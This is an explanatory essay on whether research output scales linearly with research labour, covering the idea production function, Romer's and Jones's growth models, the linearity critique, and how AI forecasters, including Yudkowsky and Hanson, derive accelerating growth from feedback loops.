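# Linear and other simple models of how research output depends on labour

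## What does it mean for research output to be linear in labour?

The simplest assumption is that research output is linear in labour, meaning that it rises in proportion to the amount of research work. Output here is the new ideas or technical improvement that a field produces in a given period. Under this assumption, a field that grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 advances ten times as fast.

Economists need a rule of this kind because many models of growth attribute rising living standards to new ideas, which people have to find. AI forecasters need one to estimate how the pace of research would change if AI systems could do the work of a very large number of extra researchers. The answer depends heavily on how much each addition to the workforce adds to research output.

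### The idea production function

The rate at which new ideas arrive depends on how many researchers are at work and on how much people already know. Economists write this as an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology or knowledge, and research output is dA/dt, the amount added to A per unit of time. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The general form comes from Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and most of the argument about it concerns the exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi).

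The exponent λ is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in output that follows a one per cent change in an input. If λ is 0.5, one per cent more researchers produce about half a per cent more new ideas. For larger changes, multiplying labour by k multiplies output by k^λ, so doubling the researchers when λ is 0.5 multiplies output by about 1.41. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles output. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, specifies that this doubling applies at a point in time, for a given stock of knowledge. He also suspects that the true value of λ is below 1, because people who work at the same time may duplicate one another's work.

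The exponent φ measures the net effect of existing knowledge on how much each researcher produces. Past discoveries may make today's researchers more productive, which economists call standing on shoulders, and this pushes φ above zero. But past discoveries can also make new ones harder to find. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If that effect dominates, φ is negative. A fourfold increase in knowledge doubles what each researcher produces if φ is 0.5 and halves it if φ is −0.5.

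Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives an equation for percentage growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting the equation to data, uses this version, with β in place of 1 − φ. When β is above zero, the percentage growth rate falls over time if the research workforce stays constant. The paper also uses the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research and usually written r, which is the number of times technology doubles when the cumulative research input doubles.

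### Three claims that go by the name "linear"

A linear model of research can be one in which output is proportional to labour (λ = 1). Growth theorists, however, often use "linear" to mean that new knowledge is proportional to existing knowledge (φ = 1), so that a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage rate of growth for ever. The "linearity critique" of growth models that Jones discusses concerns the assumption that φ = 1: if φ is slightly below 1, growth with a constant workforce fades, and if it is slightly above, growth explodes. The critique does not apply to λ, which determines whether doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's output. People confuse the two meanings partly because the best-known early model, which Paul Romer published in 1990, sets both exponents to 1.

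Some economists use "linear" for a historical pattern in which technology rises by equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) made this claim about total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given quantities of capital and labour. The fullest statement is *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), which sets American productivity to 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 per cent growth at the start. After 40 years productivity had doubled, so the percentage rate had halved, and after 60 years the rate was down to about one per cent. In Philippon's longer series, the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

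Each of these claims can hold while the other two fail. The table shows three invented fields that each start with 100 researchers and a knowledge index of 100, and add 2 points to the index in the first year.

| Field | Points added a year, 100 researchers, index at 100 | With 400 researchers, index at 100 | With 100 researchers, index at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, φ = 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| λ = 0.5, φ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
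| λ = 0.5, φ = 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the top row, output is proportional to labour, so four times as many researchers add four times as many points. With a constant workforce, the index gains more points each year, but its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent as it rises to 400. In the middle row, a constant workforce keeps growth at 2 per cent indefinitely, but quadrupling the researchers only doubles output. In the bottom row, a constant workforce adds the same number of points every year, although neither exponent is 1.

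Whether knowledge advances by equal steps each year depends partly on how the number of researchers changes. A field with λ = 1 and φ = −1 would also advance by equal steps if its workforce doubled every time its knowledge doubled. Callum Jones and his co-authors interpret their result as evidence that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. That interpretation works if effective research labour was roughly constant. If it rose a lot while the steps stayed the same size, φ must be below zero or λ must be small.

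Research output can be proportional to labour at any given time even if ideas are getting harder to find. The most common mistake is to treat evidence of the latter as evidence against proportionality. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence against a model in which both exponents are 1, but it doesn't determine λ, the exponent on labour. Chip research could be exactly linear in labour today, so that twice as many engineers would achieve the next doubling in half the time, even though each engineer contributes less than an eighteenth of what an engineer did in the early 1970s.

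### What counts as output

Nobody observes A directly, so anyone fitting the equation has to choose a proxy for it. Different proxies can give differently shaped curves for the same work.

Papers are the easiest research output to count. If a field takes on ten times as many researchers and each publishes at the old rate, the number of papers rises tenfold, even if half of them report a result that someone else has already found. A paper count is therefore close to linear in labour almost by construction, and it is weak evidence about knowledge. Patent counts have a similar weakness. Erdil and colleagues point out that they also depend on intellectual property law, which can change while research stays the same. Another problem is that economists have used patents to measure research input as well as output.

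Productivity is closer to what growth theorists care about, but statisticians have to infer it from other figures. They estimate how much of a country's output its capital and educated labour can account for, and attribute the rest to productivity. Erdil and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on the inputs. Official figures for Chinese output imply that productivity grew by 3.6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004, while another series, with higher output in 1978, implies growth near zero. An estimate of what Chinese research achieved would therefore be of little use until someone had determined which series to trust.

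In software, the usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computation a program needs to reach the same performance as before. Erdil and colleagues use it to track Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. Efficiency rose in small steps until it jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. No one could have predicted this jump from the number of people working on the engine. A single efficiency figure also hides variation, since an improvement may save far more computation on a large problem than on a small one, and progress on a narrow test may be faster than progress on a broad one.

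The value of φ depends on the scale of the measure as well as the measure itself. Suppose a team of constant size each year halves the computation its program needs. The program's efficiency goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is growth by equal percentages and gives φ = 1. The team could equally well count halvings, and the series would go 0, 1, 2, 3, which is growth by equal amounts and gives φ = 0. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the scale on which exponential growth in research input would eventually produce exponential growth in A.

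This kind of relabelling does not change the labour exponent λ, because at any given moment it multiplies the rate of output by the same factor however many people are at work. This holds only for rates at a given moment, not for totals over a longer period. Over a full year, a team might manage one halving, which takes efficiency from 1 to 2, while a team twice the size manages two, which takes it from 1 to 4. The gains are 1 point and 3 points, so an analyst who compared yearly totals would conclude that doubling the labour had tripled the output.

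### What counts as labour

Headcount is also an imperfect measure, because 200 people who spend half their time teaching supply less research labour than 200 full-time researchers. Modellers therefore use effective labour, which converts whatever is doing the research into an equivalent number of standard researchers, adjusting for hours, speed and quality.

In the fuller model in *Growth and Ideas*, Jones replaces the number of researchers with their total human capital, which is their number multiplied by the skill of each. Skill rises with the time a person has spent acquiring it. A hundred researchers with one and a half times the standard skill count as 150. The same calculation can be applied to AI systems. In a made-up example, 1,000 copies of an AI system run all 168 hours of the week, compared with 40 for a person, and think five times as fast, but their work is half as good per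 unit of thinking. The hours multiply the count by 4.2, the speed by 5 and the quality by 0.5, so the copies count as 10,500 researchers. Hours and speed are fairly easy to measure, so most of the judgment goes into estimating quality.

The amount of human research labour is often estimated from spending. Dividing a research budget by researchers' wages gives an approximate number of people and avoids counting a pay rise as extra research. This works less well when a field expands quickly, because new recruits may be less productive than the average researcher already there. Ekerdt and Wu raised this objection in 2023, and Erdil and colleagues cite it. The problem can affect estimates of λ. If headcount rises tenfold but effective labour and output both rise only sevenfold, the field is linear in effective labour, but a simple headcount would make returns appear to diminish.

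The measure of labour also depends on whom it includes. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues could make a case for counting only the people on the leading projects or for counting everyone who works on game-playing programs. While a field is young, the narrow group can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from a smaller base. The number of researchers may therefore grow tenfold by one count and by far less by the other.

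Exceptional ability is the hardest thing to convert into units of average labour. Under the linear rule, someone who produces three times as much as an average researcher counts as three average researchers. But it seems quite possible that no number of average physicists, working side by side for a month, would produce what one exceptional physicist produces in that month. If so, no number of average physicists is equivalent to the exceptional one, and the problem is worse for AI systems whose abilities might lie outside the human range.

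Tom Davidson, a researcher who models how AI could speed up its own development, largely accepts the point about the exceptional individual but defends the conversion anyway. He asks how many average researchers would match one who is slightly above average, which can be answered at least in principle, and then chains such steps together. In his illustration, raising everyone's ability by one standard deviation has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers. Either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast, so progress in this example is not linear in the number of researchers. Six such steps make progress about 11 times as fast, which his model represents as 729 times as many researchers. That number is a measure of ability, not a claim that a real group of that size would do as well, and it works as long as each further step in ability brings the same proportional gain as the one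 before.

The whole argument depends on that last condition, which is an extrapolation from differences among humans. It could fail in either direction. A mind with a very different range of knowledge might easily find many ideas that no earlier researcher could have reached, in which case the later steps would add more than the early ones. Davidson thinks this plausible, and proposes looking at whether the gain from ability grows as one approaches the very best people in a field. The conversion still appears imprecise, since his own estimates of it differ. His central assumptions implied that a tenfold increase in effective training compute (the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms) would make research progress 4 times as fast, but when he worked out the same quantity from a survey of researchers at AI laboratories, he got 2.2.

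### What ten times and a hundred times the labour yield

With output and effective labour defined, the opening question has an exact answer in the linear case. If λ = 1, the equation can be rearranged so that knowledge is on one side and labour on the other:

A^(−φ) dA = δ L dt

The right-hand side adds up researcher-years, so how far the field gets depends on how many researcher-years it has used, not on when it used them. A thousand researchers working for one year take the field exactly as far as a hundred working for ten. This holds for every value of φ, as the next table shows for a field that starts at an index of 100 and at first adds 2 points a year with 100 researchers.

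| Effect of existing knowledge | Index after 10 years with 100 researchers, or 1 year with 1,000 | Index after 100 years with 100 researchers, or 1 year with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | 122 | 739 |
| φ = 0 | 120 | 300 |
| φ = −1 | 118 | 224 |

Under the linear rule, extra researchers save the same amount of time whether or not ideas get harder to find, although this greatly affects how far a century of work goes. In one year, 1,000 people make the progress that 100 people would have made over the next ten years. If research is getting harder, that is less than 100 people made over the last ten. The calculation also assumes that the workforce stays at its new size. If better technology itself supplies more effective researchers, as it might with AI, L keeps rising after the first jump.

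On the linear rule, a field with ten times the labour makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years at the old staffing, and with a hundred times the labour it makes a hundred years' worth. Any rival rule must also give a figure for each of these two cases.

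## Why do growth models start from a linear assumption?

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, chose the linear rule largely to keep the mathematics simple, and said so. Growth theorists did not derive it from measurements of research. Romer wanted to explain why firms pay for invention and how their spending affects growth, and for that purpose it mattered little whether twice as many researchers would produce exactly twice as many inventions. The assumption matters much more when estimating what a hundred times as many researchers would produce.

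### Romer's equation

In Romer's model, knowledge is a count of designs for new goods, A. A researcher produces new designs at a rate δHA, where H is the researcher's human capital, or skill. Every researcher can use the whole stock of designs at once, because a design is nonrival: one person's use of it leaves it fully available to everybody else. Adding up all the researchers gives

dA/dt = δ H_A A

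where H_A is the total human capital employed in research. This is the general idea production function with human capital as the measure of labour and both exponents set to 1.

Romer separates what the equation claims about the world from what it assumes for convenience. He makes two substantive claims: that putting more human capital into research yields new designs at a faster rate, and that a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher more productive. An engineer today may have as many years of education as one a century ago, but can also draw on the design problems solved since then. Romer calls the exact proportionality, in human capital and in knowledge, a functional form assumption. He puts it in the same category as leaving equipment and unskilled labour out of research.

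He adds that proportionality in human capital is not important for how his model behaves over time. The model's economy has a fixed amount of human capital and, once growth is steady, a fixed share of it works in research. Raising a constant to the power of 0.5 gives another constant, so growth would be just as steady with λ at 0.5 as at 1.

The difficulty Romer does mention is about pay. If λ is 1, the last researcher hired adds as much as the average one, so paying each researcher the value of that contribution uses up all of the research sector's revenue. If λ is 0.5, the last researcher adds only half the average, so the same wage rule would leave half the revenue unallocated, and the model would need another rule for who receives it.

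Elsewhere in his paper, Romer gives an example in which a disk drive's capacity rises less than proportionally with the labour spent designing it. A firm can spend 10,000 hours of engineering time to design a 20-megabyte drive, or 20,000 hours to design a 30-megabyte one. Twice the labour yields 1.5 times the capacity, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.58. Romer uses the example to make a different point, about production, and the capacity of one drive is not a count of designs. Still, the example suggests that he did not regard proportionality as a law of research.

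### Reasons for making output proportional to labour

The most direct argument for proportionality is that the work of separate researchers adds up. If 100 researchers each make a discovery every five years on average, together they make 20 a year, and 10,000 such researchers make 2,000. Kremer (1993) similarly assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) apply the idea to AI research in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, where they describe the rate at which scientists create ideas as the number of scientists multiplied by a constant discovery rate.

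Researchers' expected discoveries add up even if the researchers are not strictly independent, for example because they share methods and succeed or fail together. But each researcher's discovery rate must not depend on how many others are at work, and the researchers must make different discoveries. Both conditions may nearly hold when a large field takes on a few more people. They are much less likely to hold when 10,000 people work on problems that used to occupy 100. Romer's sum also relies on free access to knowledge. If a field grows by splitting into more firms that keep their results secret, each researcher can use a smaller share of what the field knows, and total output rises less than in proportion.

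Comparisons of research groups seem to offer some support for the linear assumption. Most analyses have found that papers per member either stay the same or fall as a group grows. *Research groups*, a paper on how large such groups should be, describes an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health. Berg found that laboratories with more funding from the institutes published more papers up to about $750,000 a year, and fewer beyond that.

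Even a perfectly proportional result would not show that a whole field's output is proportional to its labour, because these comparisons are between groups working at the same time. Suppose every group loses a fifth of its discoveries to competitors who make them first. Large and small groups lose the same share, so output looks proportional to group size. If the whole field doubled in size, the share lost might rise to a third, and no comparison between groups within the field would reveal the increase.

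Another argument comes from calculus. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a straight line is a good approximation if research labour changes by only a few per cent. This justifies a line whose slope is λ, but researchers still have to estimate λ. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that output rises with the square root of labour. The straight line that touches the curve at the present workforce then has a slope of 0.5. For a 5 per cent increase in labour, it predicts 2.5 per cent more output, close to the true figure of 2.47 per cent. The proportional rule has a slope of 1 and predicts 5 per cent, about twice the true gain.

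The next table compares the two lines with the true curve. Output with the present workforce is 1.

| Labour multiplied by | True output (λ = 0.5) | Line that touches the curve | Proportional rule (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 50.5 | 100 |

If output grows as the square root of labour, the tangent line's error for small changes is about x²/8, where x is the fractional increase in labour. At 5 per cent this is 0.0003 of initial output, which no one could detect in data on research. The error grows quickly, and at a hundred times the labour the tangent line gives five times too much output, while the proportional rule gives ten times too much. More generally, if output grows as labour to the power λ, the proportional rule overstates output by a factor of k^(1−λ) when labour rises k-fold. Over a large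 range this is noticeable even when λ is close to 1. If λ is 0.9, for example, a hundred times the labour gives 63 times the output.

The power rule is also an extrapolation, though a less drastic one. An elasticity of 0.5 measured from modest changes in staffing may not stay at 0.5 as the workforce grows a hundredfold.

Setting λ to 1 also removes a parameter, which makes an argument easier to follow and check. A reader can add up researcher-years and see which conclusions come from the other assumptions. Douglas and Verstyuk also give a statistical reason for using as few free parameters as possible, which is that a few decades of yearly figures, each closely related to the one before, amount to a small sample.

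Douglas and Verstyuk's model, however, gives labour an exponent of 0.8 rather than 1. They divide research inputs into people and computing power, and choose 0.8 because pay accounts for about that share of the value added by American research and development firms. This inference assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both inputs doubles output. They conclude that increases in labour "translate almost fully into research output". That is a fair description of doubling labour, which would multiply output by 1.74 if computing power stayed the same, but a hundredfold increase would multiply output by only about 40.

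Even economists who rejected Romer's equation have often kept its assumption that research output is proportional to labour. In *Growth*, a review of the disagreement, Jones (1998) writes the main alternative as dA/dt = δLA^φ, with φ below 1. This simplification loses little if the question is how fast technology grows in the long run. If labour enters more generally as L^λ and the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/(1 − φ). For a given n, λ and φ affect this rate only through the ratio λ/(1 − φ), the returns to research.

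Suppose research labour has grown by 4 per cent a year and technology by 2 per cent. A model with λ = 1 and φ = −1 fits these figures exactly, and so does a model with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0. An economist who wants to project the same trend forward can use either, and may as well choose λ = 1 because it is simpler. But the choice of λ matters greatly if labour suddenly rises a hundredfold, because research output then immediately rises a hundredfold in the model with λ = 1 and tenfold in the model with λ = 0.5.

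A modeller might still defend a linear assumption as a neutral starting point, since it lies between diminishing and increasing returns. But the argument for proportionality in ordinary production does not apply to research. A firm that builds a second factory identical to its first, with the same number of workers, should double its output, and as Romer stresses, it can use the same design in both. Copying a research project adds nothing new.

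Whether the linear assumption (λ = 1) is neutral also depends on what one believes about λ. It is the middle case if 0.5 and 1.5 seem equally likely, but the upper limit if 0.5 and 1 do. Even when it is the middle case, the linear forecast can be far below the average forecast. A hundred times the labour gives 10 times the output if λ is 0.5 and 1,000 times if λ is 1.5. The average is 505 times, about five times the linear forecast. But for a 5 per cent increase in labour, the average differs from the linear forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

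### Why knowledge is a different case

Romer could have changed the exponent on labour and kept steady growth, but he could not have changed the exponent on knowledge, φ. A quantity grows at a steady percentage rate only if its change is proportional to its current level, as with a bank balance that earns a constant rate of interest. With a constant number of researchers, φ therefore has to be exactly 1.

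A small departure from φ = 1 makes little difference at first. If the workforce is constant and technology initially grows by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate after a century is 1.7 per cent with φ at 0.9 and 2.5 per cent with φ at 1.1. After 500 years, it is 1 per cent with φ at 0.9, while with φ at 1.1 the equation gives an infinite level of technology. By contrast, if φ stays at 1, lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 changes how fast a given workforce makes progress but leaves the growth rate constant over time.

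Romer acknowledged that this choice produces his model's unbounded growth, which he called "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If each researcher's productivity did not keep up with the stock of knowledge, wages for skilled people in manufacturing would grow faster than what they could earn in research. People would leave research, and growth would slow. Romer said that theory could not determine whether research opportunities were running out, and he defended φ = 1 because recent history gave no evidence that they were. Bloom and colleagues have since found considerable evidence that they are. Romer's other defence holds up better because he was interested in how policy and trade affect growth, and what happens at levels of knowledge far above today's has little bearing on that.

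### The linearity critique

In *Population and Ideas*, Charles Jones (1998) turned Romer's admission into a general question about growth theory. He writes that every model of sustained growth is linear in some sense, and that much of the literature amounts to a search for the right place to put the linear equation. Some models of the 1980s put it in physical capital, Robert Lucas put it in human capital, and Romer put it in ideas. Because the conclusions are so sensitive to this equation, Jones thinks it reasonable to require an intuitive and compelling reason for its form. Producing steady growth is not such a reason, because steady growth is what the model was supposed to explain.

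Romer's central insight was that ideas are nonrival, so a single invention can benefit any number of people. This was supposed to be the main reason for growth. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, considers a model in which ideas are rival, and an economy uses up knowledge as it does machines or labour. The model keeps the linear equation, in which a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage growth of knowledge. Income per person still grows steadily, so the linear equation, which is itself unsupported, can produce growth without nonrivalry.

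His own solution is to make the equation for population growth linear. People reproduce in proportion to their number, so if each generation is 20 per cent larger than the last, births also rise by 20 per cent. This requires no special assumption about research. Population growth alone does not raise income per person, but it does when combined with nonrival ideas, because more people means more researchers, who find more ideas that everyone can use.

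When φ = 0, knowledge can grow exponentially even though the equation is not linear in knowledge. A constant workforce would add the same number of ideas every year, so percentage growth would fade. If the workforce doubles every 35 years, so does the number of ideas added each year, and eventually the total stock does too. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the growth but population growth sets its long-run rate. These models also avoid a problem in Romer's equation, which implies that the growth rate rises without limit as the research workforce grows, contrary to what happened in the twentieth century.

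The linear equation is more natural for population, but some difficulties remain. Births are proportional to the number of parents, other things being equal, but steady growth also requires the number of children per parent to stay constant and high enough for the population to grow, and nothing guarantees this. The theory is also about the very long run. Jones found that population growth accounted for far from all of American economic growth over the past 75 years. Moving a larger share of people into research can also sustain economic growth for decades, but that share cannot rise for ever.

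Other economists tried to keep φ = 1 and remove the unwanted effect of population in a different way. In the models that Jones reviews in *Growth*, the number of product lines rises in proportion to population. If the population doubles, there are twice as many researchers but also twice as many products to improve, so each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. As Jones observes, this requires another exponent, the one relating the number of products to population, to be exactly 1. If the number of products rises slightly less than in proportion to population, each product gets more and more researchers and growth accelerates again. If it rises slightly more, each product gets fewer and fewer researchers and this source of growth dies away.

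The economist Jakub Growiec doubts that economists can use the linearity critique to choose between models. In *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, he argues that any model with steady exponential growth needs some parameter to take an exact value, so a linear equation is no reason to reject a model. Growiec (2010) extended the result, and he counts Jones's move to population as one way of relocating the linear equation. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) defend models in the tradition of Romer as more general than they appear. They also note how much the alternative depends on population, since it is hard to think of any other input that people do not produce and that can keep growing.

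Growiec shows that Jones cannot object to linearity as such, but Jones asked what justifies putting it in a particular equation. Births give a reason that anyone can check, while Romer's equation still lacks corresponding evidence. Horii (2023) notes in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that observations of firms and industries have not yet confirmed that knowledge spillovers have the exact strength such models need. There may also be no exact value anywhere, and growth may have been only roughly steady. With φ at 0.9, as calculated above, growth would drift from 2 per cent to 1.7 over a century, which would be easy to miss in the data.

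### Is the linear rule generous or conservative?

Forecasters usually worry that duplication in a large research workforce pushes λ below 1, so that the linear rule overestimates output. But larger numbers also allow people to specialise. A lone researcher has to design the experiment, build the apparatus and analyse the results, while a group can give each task to the person who does it best. If the gains from specialisation outweighed the losses from duplication, λ would exceed 1 and the linear rule would underestimate output. With λ at 1.2, a hundred times the labour would give about 250 times the output.

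There is some weak evidence for gains from specialisation. *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations*, a study of leading American university departments from 1981 to 1999, reports that scientific output and influence rise with team size, and attributes this to the division of labour. But output can rise with team size even if output per person falls. The study also found larger teams in departments with more federal funding and more prizewinning scientists, and those departments might have produced more whatever the size of their teams.

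The effect of adding researchers probably depends on the size of the field. Going from one researcher to ten can fill obvious gaps in expertise. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 in the same field probably fills few gaps and puts many more people on the same problems. The linear rule could therefore underestimate the gain from adding researchers to a very small field and overestimate it for a large one. If so, a single exponent would describe neither very well.

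The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks, because a modeller who fixes λ has to choose φ to fit the past. In the earlier example, where labour grew by 4 per cent and technology by 2, setting λ to 1 required a φ of −1. This attributes the whole shortfall in progress to problems getting harder, so the linear model predicts a larger initial gain from extra labour but a sharper slowdown as technology advances. Suppose that labour now rises a hundredfold and stays there, and set today's technology at 1. After one year, technology is at 2.2 in the linear model and 1.2 in the model with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0. After ten years the figures are 6.4 and 3. Both models reach 19 after 90 years, and from then on the linear model gives the lower figure.

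## How do forecasters get accelerating growth from a linear model?

The examples so far treat the number of researchers as set outside the model. AI forecasters drop this assumption. If AI systems do the research, and the research makes AI systems better or cheaper to run, then every advance adds to the supply of research labour, and growth can speed up without anyone hiring more people. Whether it does depends on both exponents of the idea production function, so a field can slow down even if it is linear in labour, or accelerate despite strongly diminishing returns to labour.

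### The feedback, step by step

The starting point is the same equation as before:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Suppose that A measures the quality of AI software, in units such that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Effective labour is then proportional to technology, so L = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(λ+φ)

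Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves. If the sum is 1, the growth rate stays constant and technology grows exponentially. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls, although technology keeps improving.

Comparing one doubling of technology with the next shows the same thing. With a constant workforce, each doubling would take 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. But the last doubling of technology also doubled the labour, which makes research 2^λ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before.

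The returns to research, r, equal λ/(1 − φ), so when φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ exceeds 1. If φ is 1, r has no finite value, and growth accelerates for any λ above zero. In the linear case, where λ = 1, growth accelerates whenever φ is above zero.

The step L = cA assumes that AI supplies all the research labour. While people still do part of the work, doubling AI quality may raise effective labour by much less than 100 per cent. If it raised labour by only 41 per cent, so that L grew as the square root of A, r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy, in which output can take off if automation of innovation goes far enough.

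### Computers that design computers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, put forward a well-known version of this argument in the 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson quotes it in a mailing-list message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996). Yudkowsky starts from the premise that computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, he argues, it doubles every two years of their subjective time, and so becomes infinite four years after such programs match human researchers.

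The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then move to the new machines and think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. These times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

In this argument, both exponents in the equation equal 1. A team of constant size and speed would double computer power every two years for ever, so φ = 1, and a team that thinks twice as fast would do exactly twice as much in the same time, so λ = 1. The next table changes these values while keeping the first doubling at two years.

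| λ | φ | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Total time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 | 6.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2, 2.38, 2.83, 3.36 | No limit |

These figures assume that the researchers upgrade their machines only when speed has doubled. If they upgraded continuously, the series in the first row would end after 2.9 years instead of 4.

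Growth still explodes in the second row, which drops the linear assumption, but it accelerates much more slowly. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half in the first row and a month in the second. Once the loop is running, only the sum of the exponents matters, so a field with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 would produce exactly the same series as the second row, and nobody could tell from the path of the explosion alone whether research was linear in labour.

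In his 1996 message, Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years. The second objection is about φ, since chip companies kept to their schedule only by employing more and more researchers.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Research labour rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, so r is near 5. If density stands in for speed and λ is 1, then φ is about 0.8, and the series ends after 4.7 years instead of 4. If λ is 0.5, φ has to be about 0.9 to fit the same history, and the series takes about 8 years. In this example, the increasing difficulty of the problems makes less difference than the exponent on labour.

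The infinite endpoint comes only from extending the equation forever. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) said he had meant the argument to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for assuming that the doubling time in subjective years would stay the same indefinitely, or that AI systems would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He also thought the argument left out the more important possibility of researchers who were more intelligent, not just faster.

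### Faster researchers and more researchers

Yudkowsky returned to the example in a long debate with Hanson in 2008. In Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the researchers are "uploads", human minds running as software on the chips that they design. He writes y for the total subjective time that has passed and assumes that computer speed grows exponentially with it, as e^y. Subjective time passes at a rate equal to computer speed, so

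dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at the finite time C. It is the continuous version of the doublings that each take less time than the last.

In the same post, Yudkowsky denies that research output is linear in the number of researchers. He writes that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. This contradicts λ = 1, which implies that only the total number of researcher-years matters. So he treated output as proportional to researchers' speed but not to their number.

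He reasons that a team that thinks a hundred times as fast takes the same steps in the same order, each building on the last, and its members duplicate each other's work no more than they used to. Adding people only adds work that can go on at the same time, but many steps can't start until somebody has finished an earlier one.

Elsewhere in the debate he used this to argue for a minimum gain. Someone with chips that are a hundred times faster can run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many researchers, or choose a mixture, and a sensible owner will choose whichever produces the fastest progress. The gain must therefore be at least the hundredfold gain from speed alone. Evidence that extra researchers duplicate each other's work does not weaken this argument, because the owner need not add any.

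The argument works only if the owner can choose between faster minds and more copies. Extra computing power often comes as more processors working side by side, and these speed up a mind only if its computation can be divided among them. Yudkowsky assumed that it could be, because the human brain does so much in parallel. He also assumed that the uploads were not yet using all the parallel hardware they could. Once they were, further processors could only run more copies, and the gain from more copies could be less than proportional.

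Hanson held that the simplest growth models should have a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. A model in which only speed varies implicitly holds everything else fixed. When Yudkowsky pressed him, Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably give research its own rule for how labour depends on the workers' speed. In doing so, he conceded the main point about the exponent, since the same amount of "effective labour" could then have different effects depending on whether it came from faster workers or more workers.

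Hanson also objected more broadly to placing much confidence in a new model. Hundreds of economists had spent decades testing the standard growth models against data and against each other, while Yudkowsky had devised his own for the occasion. Hanson preferred his own earlier model of an economy with machine workers, adapted from a standard one. Yudkowsky replied that this model only made labour cheaper and left out minds faster than human ones. Both criticisms seem fair. Economists had tested their models in a world where everyone thinks at about the same speed, so the tests could not show what happens when that changes.

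Hanson also called the model in *Sustained Strong Recursion* "extremely stark" and pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another without producing accelerating growth. This is true of the equation, where a loop with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.25 slows down even though every advance adds labour. Yudkowsky accepted that a loop with weak enough returns would slow down, but he and Hanson disagreed about whether research by AI would have such weak returns.

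### Everything else has to speed up too

In his case for a linear gain from speed, Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that everything the researchers wait for speeds up with them. In his example, the uploads have sensors and robotic manipulators that keep pace with their thinking, and the factories, investors and customers all run on the same chips. He wrote that if sensors and manipulators were the limiting resource, the calculation should use their rate of improvement instead of the computers'.

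Even a small delay prevents the explosion if it does not shrink. Suppose that a doubling takes 24 months, of which researchers spend 18 thinking and 6 waiting for a factory. If the thinking time halves with each doubling but the wait stays the same, the next doubling takes 15 months, the one after that 10.5, and the one after that 8.25. The doubling time approaches 6 months, so growth approaches a steady exponential rate four times as fast as at the start.

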